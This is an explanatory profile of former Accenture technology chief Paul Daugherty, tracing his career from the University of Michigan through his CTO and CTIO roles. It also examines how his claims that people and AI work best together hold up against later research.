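# Paul Daugherty: career from the University of Michigan to Accenture technology chief

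## Who is Paul Daugherty, and how did he rise at Accenture before 2012?

Paul Daugherty is a technology executive, investor and author who spent 38 years at Accenture, which advises large organisations and builds and runs their computer systems. He studied computer engineering at the University of Michigan, joined the firm in 1986, became its chief technology officer (CTO) in 2012, later ran its whole technology business, and retired in 2024. Outside Accenture, he is known mostly for two books written with his colleague H. James Wilson, *Human + Machine* (2018) and *Radically Human* (2022). The books' central claim is that companies gain most from artificial intelligence when it works with people.

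Daugherty made that argument from within Accenture, which now has more than 800,000 employees and is paid by many of the world's largest companies to plan and install their technology. He could see first-hand what clients tried and how it turned out. He also had a stake in the argument, because Accenture earns fees by reorganising work and does better when its clients believe that AI requires reorganisation.

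Much less is public about how he got there. The fullest career history is the Disruptor Awards biography *Paul Daugherty*. The profile by The Key Executives shares long phrases with it, and both probably draw on text that Accenture wrote, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate.

### From Arthur Andersen to Accenture

In 1986, Daugherty joined the consulting practice of Arthur Andersen, then one of the largest American accounting firms. The practice became a separate business, Andersen Consulting, in 1989 and took the name Accenture in 2001. Daugherty himself uses the shorthand "joined Accenture in 1986" in Voices in AI's *A Conversation with Paul Daugherty*, a 2018 podcast interview.

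In a statement published in Fortune's *Sorry Accenture* (2009), Accenture denied any part in the scandal at Enron, the energy company audited by Arthur Andersen. It said that Andersen Consulting had been a separate legal entity since 1989 and that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had recognised this in 1990. The two firms were legally separate, but after 1989 they still shared a name, a coordinating body (Andersen Worldwide) and an annual profit-sharing agreement. Arthur Andersen also formed a new consulting practice, so two Andersen firms were selling consulting at once.

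Andersen Consulting offered services from strategy to outsourcing, according to *Shaheen's Advice Machine*, Chief Executive's 1990s profile of George Shaheen, who had led the firm since 1989. In outsourcing, a client pays an outside firm to run part of its operations. Marianne Hedin, an analyst at the research company IDC, named IBM, EDS and McKinsey among Andersen Consulting's main rivals but thought no competitor matched its full range of services.

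The two firms ended their dispute in arbitration. Arthur Andersen asked for $14.6 billion, or about $7.7 million for each of its 1,900 equity partners. According to *The Collapse of Arthur Andersen* (2009), in the trade magazine Consulting, the arbitrator let Andersen Consulting leave on Monday 7 August 2000 but required it to give up the Andersen name and about $1 billion it had already set aside under the profit-sharing agreement. The same date appears in a submission on file at the FEC, the US election regulator, which had to consider whether the two firms' political committees were still connected. Shore (2025), in *The 25th-anniversary story of Accenture's name*, recalls that the news reached his naming team on a Tuesday, presumably the next day.

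The ruling left less than five months to find a new name. According to Accenture's *Andersen Consulting Announces New Name*, the winning suggestion came from Kim Petersen, a consultant in the Norwegian practice, and the change took effect on 1 January 2001. (The name Andersen Consulting is in use again: Andersen's *Connolly, David* introduces the president of a present-day firm with that name, which is not the one Daugherty joined.)

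On 19 April 2001, Accenture's partners voted to turn the partnership into a public company, and the firm filed to raise $1 billion the same day (CNNfn, *Accenture files $1B IPO*, 2001). The listing followed in July. Beltran's *Accenture IPO on tap* (2001) reported on 14 July that the firm would attempt the sale that week. In May 2002, the shares were trading in New York at $20, according to Accenture's *Form 424B4* (2002).

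By 2001, Daugherty had spent 15 years at Accenture. The firm's registration document, *Form S-1* (2001), reports more than 70,000 employees in 46 countries and clients that included 84 of the world's 100 largest companies. Revenue had nearly doubled, from $4.9 billion in the year to August 1996 to $9.8 billion in the year to August 2000.

### Michigan and the Hofstadter course

Daugherty holds a bachelor's degree in computer engineering from Michigan, where he now sits on a board of the computer science programme, according to The Conference Board's *Paul Daugherty*. The biographies omit the year he graduated. When podcast host Byron Reese suggested that he had joined the firm straight from college, Daugherty did not object.

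Daugherty told Reese that his interest in AI began with a course he took in 1984 with Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a Pulitzer-winning book on minds, machines and self-reference. The course, he said, "got me hooked on this whole idea of how the brain works".

The 1984 date is tight but possible. The reference entry *Hofstadter, Douglas (Richard)* places him at Indiana University until 1984 and at Michigan, as a professor of psychology, from 1984 to 1988. A course in 1984 would therefore have fallen in his first months there, most likely in the autumn term. The following March, a reporter for The Michigan Daily (1985) covered a lecture he gave on campus as Walgreen professor of Human Understanding. The only evidence for the course itself is Daugherty's word, which the Key Executives profile probably repeats.

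In those years Hofstadter studied the looseness of human concepts, or how far something can stretch and still count as the same thing. The lecture was about "Letter Spirit", his project to create a program that would take one letter in a typeface and design the rest of the alphabet to match. He had not yet written the program, but he had drawn several such alphabets by hand, including one in which every letter had the same diagonal slash.

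A second project, Copycat, dealt with analogy. Melanie Mitchell, who built the program for her doctorate under Hofstadter at Michigan, described it in the Computing Community Consortium's *Interview with Melanie Mitchell Part 1* (2021). If abc changes to abd, for example, what is the same change to ppqqrrss? Most people treat each pair of letters as a unit and answer ppqqrrtt, rather than literally replacing the last letter with d to get ppqqrrsd. Copycat reached answers like theirs by letting its stored knowledge (for instance, that b follows a) and its reading of the string keep correcting each other. Mitchell contrasted this with most neural networks, in which information flows only from input to output. When she tested the program against human volunteers, it matched them "to some extent".

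John Holland, Mitchell's other adviser at Michigan, also took a broad view of computing. He invented genetic algorithms, which improve candidate solutions by variation and selection, much as breeding does. Mitchell remembered that the department treated computation as something found throughout nature, and that people argued fiercely over whether the subject belonged with the liberal arts or with engineering. The university moved it to engineering while she was a student. It is unclear how much of this reached Daugherty, an undergraduate in computer engineering.

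Hofstadter was trying to explain thought, whereas the AI that Accenture went on to sell mostly finds patterns in large collections of business data. His course may have influenced Daugherty's view, as of 2018, that learning from data alone would not produce general intelligence. There is no sign that Daugherty worked on AI in his early years at the firm. The Key Executives credits him with "pioneering research in AI" but gives no date or project for it.

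### From new recruit to partner

When Daugherty started, he told Reese, the personal computer was brand new. The biographies credit him with a "key role" in the later shifts to client/server computing and then to internet-based systems. They do not name a client, project or office from those years, so what that role involved is unknown.

In older systems, a central mainframe did all the computing and the terminals on people's desks only displayed the results. In client/server systems, a desktop machine, the client, ran part of the program and requested data from a shared machine, the server. For a bank or an oil company, the change meant rebuilding software accumulated over decades, and Andersen Consulting sold help with every stage. In a profile from the Andersen Consulting years, the analyst firm INPUT listed the services as strategy, running data centres, and FOUNDATION, a set of software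 tools for developing client/server programs and converting old ones. INPUT also noted that the firm planned each migration around technology, personnel and process together. The firm was therefore used to selling new technology along with changes to people's jobs long before Daugherty applied that approach to AI.

He became a partner in 1999, after 13 years at the firm, compared with ten for Shaheen, who joined in 1967. Partners then owned the firm, a group of linked partnerships and corporations that they controlled, and received its profits as distributions rather than salaries. According to the registration document, income before those distributions was about $2.5 billion in the year to August 2000. CNNfn put the number of partners at 2,500 the following spring, which makes an average of roughly $1 million each, but the filing does not show what someone who had been a partner for a year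 received.

Daugherty was an owner in this sense for only about two years. As a partner, he would have had a vote in April 2001. When the firm incorporated, the partners exchanged their stakes for shares, which they could sell only in stages over eight years, and accepted what Accenture described as significant reductions in cash pay. They became employees but kept the title, so "partner" at Accenture after 2001 means a senior executive, not an owner. A biography that uses the word without giving the year leaves it unclear which is meant.

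Sometime before 2007, he also led the worldwide technology business for Resources, the Accenture division that serves energy, utility, chemical and mining companies. This is the earliest post named in the biographies.

### Chief technology architect

Around 2007, Daugherty spoke to the Dutch trade magazine Computable during a meeting of his senior staff in Amsterdam. The magazine introduced him as the first person to hold Accenture's new title of chief technology architect. It said he had worked at the firm for 21 years and led 2,400 technology architects, who decide how the parts of a large computer system fit together before others build it.

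The interview was about service-oriented architecture (SOA), a way of assembling business software from reusable parts. For example, a company writes a credit check once, and every program that needs one calls it over the network. Asked how he would explain the idea to children, Daugherty compared it to Lego bricks. He also insisted that it was more than a buzzword. Duvall (2006), in *Accenture Commits $450M to SOA*, had reported that Accenture would spend $450 million on the technology over three years.

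Donald Rippert, Accenture's CTO at the time, was less optimistic. In late 2007, he told an audience in California that SOA had so far delivered less than its promoters had promised, according to Computerworld New Zealand's *Accenture exec raises concerns over SOA shortfall* (2007). In his view, most adopters had stalled in the second of four phases: they had turned their old programs into services but had not used those services to model whole business processes. Daugherty was also selling SOA when he called it "more than a buzzword," though the two men did not flatly disagree, since Rippert still saw promise in the approach.

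Sources give different sizes for his group. Computable reported 2,400 architects, whereas the later biographies have him leading "more than 17,000 professionals" in the same post. The group may have grown by 2012. An older biography on an investor directory, *Paul Daugherty*, lists the architect's title and the oversight of 17,000 people as separate previous roles, so they may not have been one job. Most likely, the larger figure is a broader count, since it covers "professionals" who worked on advanced technology, and the biographies mention the certified architects separately as a named group.

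The biographies also say that Daugherty "founded" Accenture's cloud computing business and was "instrumental" in starting its businesses in software as a service (programs that customers rent and use over the internet), big data and open source. "Instrumental" leaves room for other founders. Founding a business inside a consulting firm usually means gathering people and services into a unit, which someone else may then run. That seems to have happened with cloud computing, in which companies rent processing and storage from providers such as Amazon instead of buying machines. CRN's *6 Questions For Accenture's Cloud Computing Captain* features Jimmy Harris, the managing director for cloud, who explained that Accenture would advise clients and connect their systems but leave the raw computing power to others. Daugherty was speaking about the subject by then. McIntire School of Commerce's *Lifting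 the Fog* (2010) lists him, as chief technology architect, on a University of Virginia panel of 19 February 2010 for business leaders deciding whether to move to the cloud.

The best evidence from the time concerns open source software, whose code anyone may read and change. In 2010 Accenture published a survey of 300 large organisations. Half described themselves as fully committed to open source and another 28% were experimenting with it, while 88% of those using it planned to spend more that year than in 2009. Daugherty called this "the coming of age of open source" and attributed the demand to quality, reliability and speed as well as cost. Accenture sold open source services, so the survey was partly advertising, but the firm had also committed people and money to open source. Red Hat's *Accenture study shows increased adoption of open source solutions* describes an innovation centre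 that Accenture had set up using products from Red Hat, an open source company. Daugherty gave keynotes at Red Hat's annual conference in 2010 and 2011. At the time of the 2011 conference, Red Hat said that more than 6,000 Accenture staff worked with open source.

The biographies are the only source for Daugherty's work on big data and software as a service. He was still chief technology architect when Accenture made him CTO in 2012.

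## What did he do as Accenture's technology chief?

Between 2012 and 2024, as Accenture's CTO and later its chief technology and innovation officer (CTIO), Daugherty worked out which technologies clients would want next and prepared the firm to sell them. From about March 2020 to August 2023, he also ran the technology services business, which brought in about $41 billion in his last year running it.

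| Dates | Title | Position in the firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 to August 2014 | CTO | Not yet on the Global Management Committee, Accenture's top executive body |
| From September 2014 | CTO | On the committee, reporting to chief executive Pierre Nanterme |
| By 2018, until early 2020 | CTIO | Bhaskar Ghosh ran technology services |
| Probably 1 March 2020 to 31 August 2023 | Group chief executive, Technology, and CTO | Daugherty ran technology services himself |
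| 1 September 2023 to 31 August 2024 | CTIO | Karthik Narain ran technology services |

### How the dates fit together

Daugherty was already CTO by 30 April 2014, when he spoke to analysts in that role, according to the transcript, Thomson Reuters' *Accenture Digital Call* (2014). Some of the trade press dated his appointment to 2014, and Mehta, in *Paul Daugherty, Bhaskar Ghosh to Take New Roles in Accenture's Tech Org*, reported that it was due that September. The transcript rules out a September start, but does not by itself confirm that he started in 2012.

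Daugherty was already Accenture's CTO when the company promoted him in September 2014. *Accenture elevates Indian exec to top leadership team* (Punit, 2014) reports that he joined the Global Management Committee and began reporting to Nanterme. It is easy to mistake this promotion for his appointment as CTO, because Martin Cole, the group chief executive for technology, was retiring and Accenture announced changes for Daugherty and Ghosh together. Ghosh, based in Bangalore, took charge of technology delivery, meaning the staff who build and maintain clients' systems. Daugherty was to handle strategy, research and relations with suppliers.

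The date Daugherty became group chief executive is harder to establish. In August 2023, Accenture credited him with leading Technology "over the last four years", in an announcement reprinted by Consulting Magazine (2023), which suggests 2019. But Accenture still gave his title as CTIO on 11 February 2020. In January 2020, it had announced a reorganisation for 1 March, with new members on the Global Management Committee. Ghosh moved at about the same time. He had been advising the new chief executive, Julie Sweet, since early 2020, according to Consultancy.in's *Accenture names Bhaskar Ghosh as global Chief Strategy Officer* (2020). The most likely date is therefore 1 March 2020, and "four years" would be three and a half rounded up. Another Accenture announcement, on 29 June 2023, quoted Daugherty and still gave him both titles.

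In August 2023, Accenture described CTIO as a "new role", although the title was not new to Daugherty. The job differed from the one he was leaving because Narain took over the business, an arrangement much like the one with Ghosh before 2020.

A later biography on the interview site CXOTalk says Daugherty was CTIO for "over a decade", which is right only if his years as CTO are included. The Disruptor Awards biography, which seems to date from about January 2017, still lists him as CTO, so he can have been CTIO for only about four years.

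### The CTO's job in 2014

On 7 October 2014, Daugherty told investors in New York that he was responsible for technology strategy, research, alliances with suppliers and new technology businesses (transcript, Thomson Reuters, *Accenture Investor & Analyst Conference 2014*, 2014). Accenture invested roughly $800 million in "key new technology capability" in fiscal 2014, which ended that August.

He did not break down the $800 million figure. Accenture's *Form 10-K* (2020), its annual filing with the US securities regulator, reports $791 million in research and development spending for fiscal 2018, four years later. The $800 million therefore probably included more than research, perhaps acquisitions.

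The research took place mainly in Accenture Technology Labs, later called Accenture Labs. The labs were based in Silicon Valley, with hubs in Europe, China and India. Their researchers looked three to five years ahead, testing new technologies and trying them with a few willing clients. Daugherty's group also looked for ideas outside the firm. He said it had screened thousands of start-ups, was working with hundreds, and was doing joint research with SAP, Microsoft and universities including MIT and Stanford.

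One of those start-ups made a headset that picked up brain waves. Accenture's researchers took it to Philips, and the two companies built a trial system for people with ALS, a disease that destroys muscle control. Patients could use it to operate a television, the heating or medical equipment. Daugherty presented the project as evidence of business impact as well as social good, but it was a proof of concept and he gave no sales figures.

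The alliances mattered more to revenue. Accenture makes much of its money by installing and adapting other companies' software, so it needs early access to that software and needs staff who know it. Daugherty told investors that Accenture had completed 100 projects on HANA, a database made by the German software company SAP, and had 75 more under way. He believed that was twice as many as its nearest competitor had.

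He also chaired the board of Avanade, a joint venture with Microsoft that installs Microsoft products. Avanade's revenue was approaching $2 billion and growing at a double-digit rate, and its clients included Delta and Hyatt. He was still on the board during his second period as CTIO, according to Avanade.

Daugherty argued that these ties gave Accenture an advantage without making it dependent, because it was close to every major supplier and could rely more on others when one lost ground. He also argued that clients valued its independence. But a firm that advises clients on what to buy while profiting from its standing with the sellers has competing interests. In 2022, Sweet told investors that work involving Accenture's top ten technology partners made up about half of its revenue (transcript of Accenture's *2022 Investor & Analyst Conference*, 2022).

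Nanterme had Daugherty open the 2014 conference with him and said this was deliberate, since no one could now write a business strategy without technology. But four other executives ran Strategy, Digital, Technology and Operations, the units that sold and delivered the work. Accenture's delivery network alone had 205,000 people, and they were not Daugherty's staff. He could influence what the firm invested in, but others were responsible for the results.

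### From research to business: the Accenture Cloud Platform

Daugherty's main example of turning research into revenue was cloud computing. He said the labs had begun work on it more than 15 years earlier, before the term existed. That would be the late 1990s. In the early 2000s, Accenture's annual forecast listed "virtualized infrastructure" as a coming trend. Cloud providers depend on virtualisation, which lets one physical computer act as several so that many customers can share it.

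As the market grew, Accenture combined its research, patents and other intellectual property in the Accenture Cloud Platform. The product helped clients choose services from several cloud providers (brokering) and run them together (orchestration). This suited Accenture's decision to leave the raw computing power to others.

By October 2014, Accenture's cloud business had revenue of more than $2 billion. Daugherty presented the platform as a key part of the business's growth but did not give its share of the revenue. The total also covered software-as-a-service projects, which he said were becoming nearly as large as traditional installations.

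Daugherty's contribution is hard to isolate. The research began more than a decade before he became CTO, and in 2014 cloud services were part of the Operations unit under Mike Salvino. If he founded the cloud business as chief technology architect, as his biographies say, his main contribution came after the early research and before the business matured.

### The Technology Vision

The Technology Vision, the forecast that named virtualisation, is Accenture's yearly report on the trends it expects to change business over the next few years. Daugherty led its development for more than a decade, according to Accenture's 2023 announcement, but he did not start it. In April 2014, he told analysts that Accenture had been publishing it for eight years, but Accenture called the 2020 report the 20th edition. The early editions may have circulated only inside the firm.

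Daugherty told the analysts that Accenture also used the report to identify trends it would turn into services. The theme for 2013 was "Every Business is a Digital Business", and by the following spring Accenture had gathered about 23,000 people into a new unit, Accenture Digital. The 2014 edition argued that companies should treat data as a supply chain, continually cleaning it and adding to it, instead of leaving it in a static warehouse. Accenture's research found that only one company in five integrated its data across the whole business. About 80% of clients surveyed were investing in analytics, but only 40% were getting the value they wanted. Daugherty called this gap, which Accenture was selling services to close, a huge opportunity.

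Later editions drew on more outside opinion. For the 2020 edition, Accenture consulted an advisory board of more than two dozen people from business, government, universities and venture capital, and interviewed nearly 100 of its own leaders. It also surveyed 6,074 executives in 25 countries and 2,000 consumers. The theme was "tech-clash", a conflict between what people expect of technology and how companies design and sell it. Daugherty said that many organisations had built digital products "just because they could". One of the five trends was that AI should add to people's work instead of merely automating it, which Daugherty also argued in his books. Only 37% of organisations reported using design principles that would support this.

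A survey of executives' beliefs and plans is weak evidence of what will happen. The forecasts have a mixed record. Mobile computing and cloud became large businesses for Accenture. In 2022 the report promoted the "Metaverse Continuum", a range of virtual worlds and related technologies that Accenture expected to affect every business. Sweet told investors that April that it was important to act at once. Her letter to shareholders in Accenture's *Driving reinvention, delivering 360° value* (2023) was largely about AI and did not mention the metaverse.

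### Running the technology business

In 2020 Daugherty took over Accenture's Technology service, a much larger organisation than he had led before. It covered cloud, security, data and AI, software engineering, and building and maintaining business systems. It also included Accenture Labs and Accenture Ventures, so he kept his research role and added the delivery work that Ghosh had run.

However, Daugherty did not have sole charge of revenue. In the same reorganisation, Accenture made three geographic markets (North America, Europe and Growth Markets) its main units, and their leaders had primary responsibility for client relationships and for meeting revenue and profit targets. A large contract with a bank in New York, for example, would count towards both the North American total and the Technology total. Accenture's October 2020 filing lists the market leaders among its executive officers,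 but not Daugherty.

According to the CXOTalk biography, during his time in charge he oversaw 400,000 employees, raised revenue by 18% a year to more than $40 billion, and acquired and integrated more than 60 companies.

Technology brought in $41 billion in fiscal 2023, or 64% of Accenture's revenue, according to Accenture's *Full-Year FY23 Performance* (2023). That fiscal year ended on 31 August 2023, Daugherty's last day in the post. The previous year's figure was $38 billion, according to Accenture's *FY2022 Performance* (2022). Accenture describes these totals as approximate because it has to use judgement when one contract covers several services.

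The biography gives no starting point for the 18% annual growth rate, which is plausible over three years but doubtful over four. Working back from $41 billion at that rate gives about $25 billion in fiscal 2020, which would have been 56% of Accenture's revenue. The figure for fiscal 2019 would be about $21 billion, or just under half. Technology's share would then have risen by some 15 percentage points in four years, which seems a lot.

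Technology grew faster than the rest of the firm. Excluding exchange-rate changes, it grew 30% in fiscal 2022, compared with 22% for Strategy & Consulting and 19% for Operations. The next year it grew 12%, while Strategy & Consulting shrank by 3%. Some of this growth came from clients rushing to modernise their systems during the pandemic, which helped the whole company. Accenture's total revenue grew by about 13% a year between fiscal 2020 and 2023.

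The staff figure is harder to check because Accenture's annual reports give a total for the whole company, 733,000 in 2023. Daugherty's 400,000 would be 55% of that, a reasonable share for a service that brought in 64% of the revenue. In April 2022, about 200,000 people worked in the technology centres in India alone.

The claim about acquisitions also fits the company's totals. Accenture bought 34 companies in fiscal 2020, 38 in fiscal 2022, according to Accenture (2022), and 25 in fiscal 2023. That is 97 without counting fiscal 2021, so more than 60 could well have gone to Technology. But "acquired" overstates Daugherty's personal role. When Accenture made Ghosh chief strategy officer in October 2020, it made him responsible for ventures and acquisitions, and the chief operating officer chaired the committee on corporate investments. Daugherty would have argued for purchases that his business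 needed and then had to integrate the companies.

### Ventures and Cloud First

Daugherty formed Accenture Ventures in 2015, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Paul Daugherty, CTO and Group Chief Executive for Technology at Accenture*. Accenture Ventures buys stakes in growing technology companies and works with them, which gives Accenture an early look at products its clients may want. The CXOTalk biography describes a portfolio of more than 80 investments and "many successful exits", meaning profitable sales of stakes, but names none of them.

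Daugherty shared control of Accenture's ventures, as he did with acquisitions. In July 2018, Omar Abbosh, then chief strategy officer, was overseeing the company's ventures and innovation programmes, according to Accenture (2018). Daugherty was the founder and, from 2020, head of the service that contained the ventures unit, but neither role means that he chose each investment.

In 2020, Accenture combined its work on moving clients to the cloud in a unit called Cloud First. Narain led it from within Daugherty's organisation, and Accenture credits him with nearly tripling the number of employees with cloud certifications. Accenture's cloud revenue grew from $1 billion in fiscal 2012, the year Daugherty became CTO, to $26 billion in fiscal 2022. These figures overstate the size of a separate cloud business, since Accenture may count the same contract under cloud, security and other priorities,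 but the growth is far too large for definitions alone to explain. Daugherty was in charge of Technology during the steepest part of the rise, but Narain ran Cloud First day to day.

### The 2023 investment in generative AI

In June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release, Accenture announced that it would invest $3 billion in its data and AI practice over three years. It planned to double its AI staff to 80,000 and to spend on software, training, ventures and acquisitions. It is unclear how much of the $3 billion was extra money. In fiscal 2023 alone, Accenture spent $2.5 billion on acquisitions and $1.3 billion on research and development, and some of that would have gone to AI anyway.

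Accenture told investors at the end of the fiscal year that it had sold about $100 million of generative AI work by June and roughly $200 million more in the following quarter. The total was less than half a percent of its $64.1 billion in revenue.

Daugherty was head of Technology when Accenture made the announcement, but Narain led the data and AI practice and took over the whole Technology business that September. As CTIO, Daugherty remained in charge of research. He directed Accenture Labs and The Dock, an innovation centre in Dublin, and worked on subjects including generative AI, quantum computing and space technology, according to The Conference Board. He held the post for a year, and Narain and Ghosh then divided his duties, CIMdata reported.

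## What did he and H. James Wilson argue about AI and work, and how has it held up?

In August 2018, Daugherty told the interview series CXOTalk that he and H. James Wilson, who led technology research at Accenture, had begun planning a book roughly two years earlier. He said people were then predicting either that robots would take over or that AI would put so many people out of work that society should prepare for a new leisure class. He and Wilson believed neither prediction and set out to make the case for combining people with machines.

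They published part of the argument in *The Jobs That Artificial Intelligence Will Create*, a 2017 MIT Sloan Management Review article written with their colleague Nicola Morini-Bianzino. *Human + Machine* followed in 2018, along with a Harvard Business Review article, *Collaborative Intelligence*. In *Radically Human* (2022), they argued that newer AI would need less data and draw more on human expertise. In 2024, they revised *Human + Machine* to cover generative AI and drew on the book for *Embracing Gen AI at Work*, a Harvard Business Review cover article.

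It is unclear how Daugherty and Wilson divided the work. Daugherty says "we" in his interviews and does not divide the credit. His name comes first on the books and Wilson's comes first on the articles, but that is only weak evidence of who led the writing.

### Redesigning work

Daugherty describes three generations of work. About a century ago, Henry Ford and the efficiency expert Frederick Taylor matched machines to workers' hands. In the 1990s, companies "re-engineered" office work, drawing flowcharts of fixed steps for employees to carry out. In the third, people contribute creativity, empathy and improvisation, AI contributes computing power, and the process can change with circumstances. He and Wilson call this "reimagining" work.

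In September 2025, in CXOTalk's *AI Reality Check*, he gave the example of a consumer goods company that had started by using AI to find better leads for its sales staff. The larger gains came from connecting sales with stock levels and delivery times, so that products reached customers faster. Daugherty therefore advises companies to pick five or seven projects that affect their main performance measures instead of a hundred small ones.

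The idea of "reimagining" processes was not entirely new. Michael Hammer, who popularised re-engineering in the 1990s, had also told companies to rethink their processes before computerising them. In 2025 Daugherty agreed that his own message was similar, but said AI affects far more of an organisation than client/server computing did.

He and Wilson sort the new work into six roles, three in which people help AI and three in which AI helps people.

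| Role | Direction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training | People help AI | Deciding how formal or cheeky a company's chatbot should be |
| Explaining | People help AI | Finding out why a system made a harmful decision |
| Sustaining | People help AI | Monitoring a system in use and correcting it |
| Amplifying | AI helps people | Predicting faults in a jet engine for a technician |
| Interacting | AI helps people | Answering routine calls so that staff can take the hard ones |
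| Embodying | AI helps people | Guiding a robot arm that works beside an assembly worker |

In 2018, Accenture was hiring people to train chatbots' personalities, and Daugherty told Voices in AI that people with a background in poetry tended to be good at it. To show why explainers and sustainers mattered, he cited the Uber self-driving car that had killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, that year. He said badly tuned software had classified her as a false alarm. He expected these roles to provide "hundreds of thousands and millions of jobs" worldwide but did not explain the estimate.

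### The study of 1,500 organisations

Daugherty and Wilson based the book on research into more than 1,500 organisations. Daugherty said they talked to thousands of executives and workers, in both low-skilled and highly skilled jobs, and looked at how people worked. They concluded "time and again" that the applications with distinctive business results were those that paired people with AI.

In these interviews, he did not explain how they chose the organisations, how they measured results, or whether they compared the pairings with projects that simply automated a job. A sample weighted towards Accenture's clients, or towards projects that had gone well, would have favoured their conclusion. He gave the same 1,500 figure at a New York University event in March 2019, according to NYU Stern's *Paul Daugherty Joins Professor Arun Sundararajan for an Author Lecture Series Event*. He used it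 again in 2025 when discussing generative AI, but it is unclear whether that was a new sample.

The individual cases are hard to check too. Daugherty described a large customer service operation in which a virtual agent handled 10% to 15% of calls. Where the company used it, 10% fewer customers left and some cross-selling improved eightfold. He did not name the company or give the starting figures, and an eightfold rise from a very low base may be worth little. The study is a useful collection of examples but weak evidence that combining people and AI works better than the alternatives.

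The conclusion also suited Accenture, which sells the redesign and retraining that the book recommends. In 2025, retired but still advising the firm, Daugherty said AI had no "easy button" and that clients would need service companies to help them. But he also applied the argument to his own industry, calling AI both a threat and an opportunity for consultants.

Daugherty said he and Wilson were donating all the proceeds from their first book to non-profit organisations that retrain mid-career workers, a group he thought was getting too little investment. He did not name the organisations or give an amount.

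### The cancer example

As evidence, Daugherty told Voices in AI that, in Harvard research on detecting breast cancer, an algorithm was about 92% accurate and a doctor about 96%, but the two together reached about 99.5%.

These figures match those in *Deep Learning for Identifying Metastatic Breast Cancer* (Wang, Khosla and colleagues, 2016). The team, from Harvard Medical School and MIT, entered a competition to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. They trained a neural network on 270 digital slides of lymph node tissue, and the organisers tested it on another 130. One pathologist examined the same test slides.

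The results were values of AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, not percentages of correct diagnoses. The AUC is the probability that, given one random slide with cancer and one without, the reader rates the cancerous slide as more suspicious. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The network scored 0.925, the pathologist 0.966 and the combination 0.995. Wang and colleagues called the pathologist's shortfall from 1 an "error rate", which made AUC easy to confuse with accuracy. The combination cut that shortfall by about 85%.

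The researchers combined the network's predictions with the pathologist's, rather than having the pathologist work with the network. The score rose because the two tended to make different mistakes. A doctor who sees an AI's answer before deciding is in a different position, because the doctor may wrongly accept or reject it. Two of the paper's five authors had co-founded PathAI, an AI pathology company.

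The example was out of date before the book appeared. *Emerging Technologies for Real‐Time Intraoperative Margin Assessment in Future Breast‐Conserving Surgery*, a review, reports that by the end of the competition in November 2016 the best algorithm had an AUC of 0.994 on its own, almost exactly the score Daugherty was still citing for the combination in 2018. Pathologists scored 0.966 with unlimited time and 0.810 under time pressure.

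### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

"Better together" can mean that a person does better with AI than without it, which researchers call augmentation. It can also mean that the person and the AI together do better than either alone, which they call synergy. Daugherty claims synergy in his cancer example.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone (augmentation), but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two was better alone (no synergy).

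The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The pair beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. Two tasks from a single experiment with the same design show this pattern, and the lymph node study fits it.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds (accuracy) | 81% | 73% | 90% |
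| Spotting fake hotel reviews (accuracy) | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Finding cancer in lymph nodes (AUC) | 0.966 | 0.925 | 0.995 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task know when to overrule the AI, while people who are worse at it overrule the AI at the wrong times. If so, the case for pairing people with AI weakens as AI improves, unless the people do something the AI cannot.

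Two years later, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using 420 papers. They again found that AI helped people, by 0.53. People working with AI still scored 0.35 below the better of the two alone, although only 171 of the 1,955 results included the test of AI alone needed for this comparison. AI agents searched for and read the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain. But the same pattern appeared in a set of studies that hardly overlaps with the earlier one.

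Recent medical trials mostly support this. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested 70 clinicians on diagnosis. Those using conventional resources scored 75%, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who got it as a second opinion scored 82%. Working with AI was clearly better than working without it, but *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews this trial and two earlier ones, found that the pairs did not reliably beat the AI alone. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors with AI also did about as well as the AI alone, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference either way.

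The trial most favourable to Daugherty and Wilson is also one of the most awkward for them, because it found that people and AI had complementary strengths, as their book predicts, but that giving doctors a chatbot was not enough to combine them. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025, later expanded), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues gave 101 American doctors cases that other doctors had referred to specialists. Access to GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, improved the doctors' plans, but the plans still scored lower than those of many AI systems alone. The doctors often left out the model's good suggestions. Had they included them, the combined plans would have beaten both the doctors and the AI.

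Daugherty and Wilson could fairly reply that this supports their argument. They recommend redesigning the work, but in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. On average, those three showed a small gain over the better of the two working alone, but the estimate was too uncertain to support a firm conclusion. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments may explain the difference.

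Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard has proposed a division of this kind for radiology. He described a study of 227 radiologists whose accuracy did not improve on average with AI help because they gave its output too little weight, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. He would let AI read the scans it is confident about and leave the rest to doctors, who would see its advice only when they were unsure. That is a redesign in Daugherty's sense, but it also takes people out of many decisions. Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues went further in a JAMA article of August 2026, writing that AI alone "may provide better patient care" than doctors assisted by AI at five cognitive tasks, as epocrates reported. Their forecast does not cover physical procedures.

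The business claim could still hold, because the experiments measure performance on set tasks, usually over a short period, and rarely cover cost, legal responsibility or what a company learns over several years. They also leave out jobs that neither people nor AI could do alone. But they do rule out Daugherty's general conclusion from the cancer study, that the best results come from people and machines deciding together.

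Neither Daugherty nor Wilson appears to have responded publicly to these findings. In *Flywheel in Focus* (2025), a newsletter from TPG, the investment firm he now advises, Daugherty repeated that "human plus machine" was the best path to success with AI. He gave no new evidence, but he tied the claim to redesigning work around people and AI agents, the version that the research supports best.

### Jobs and training

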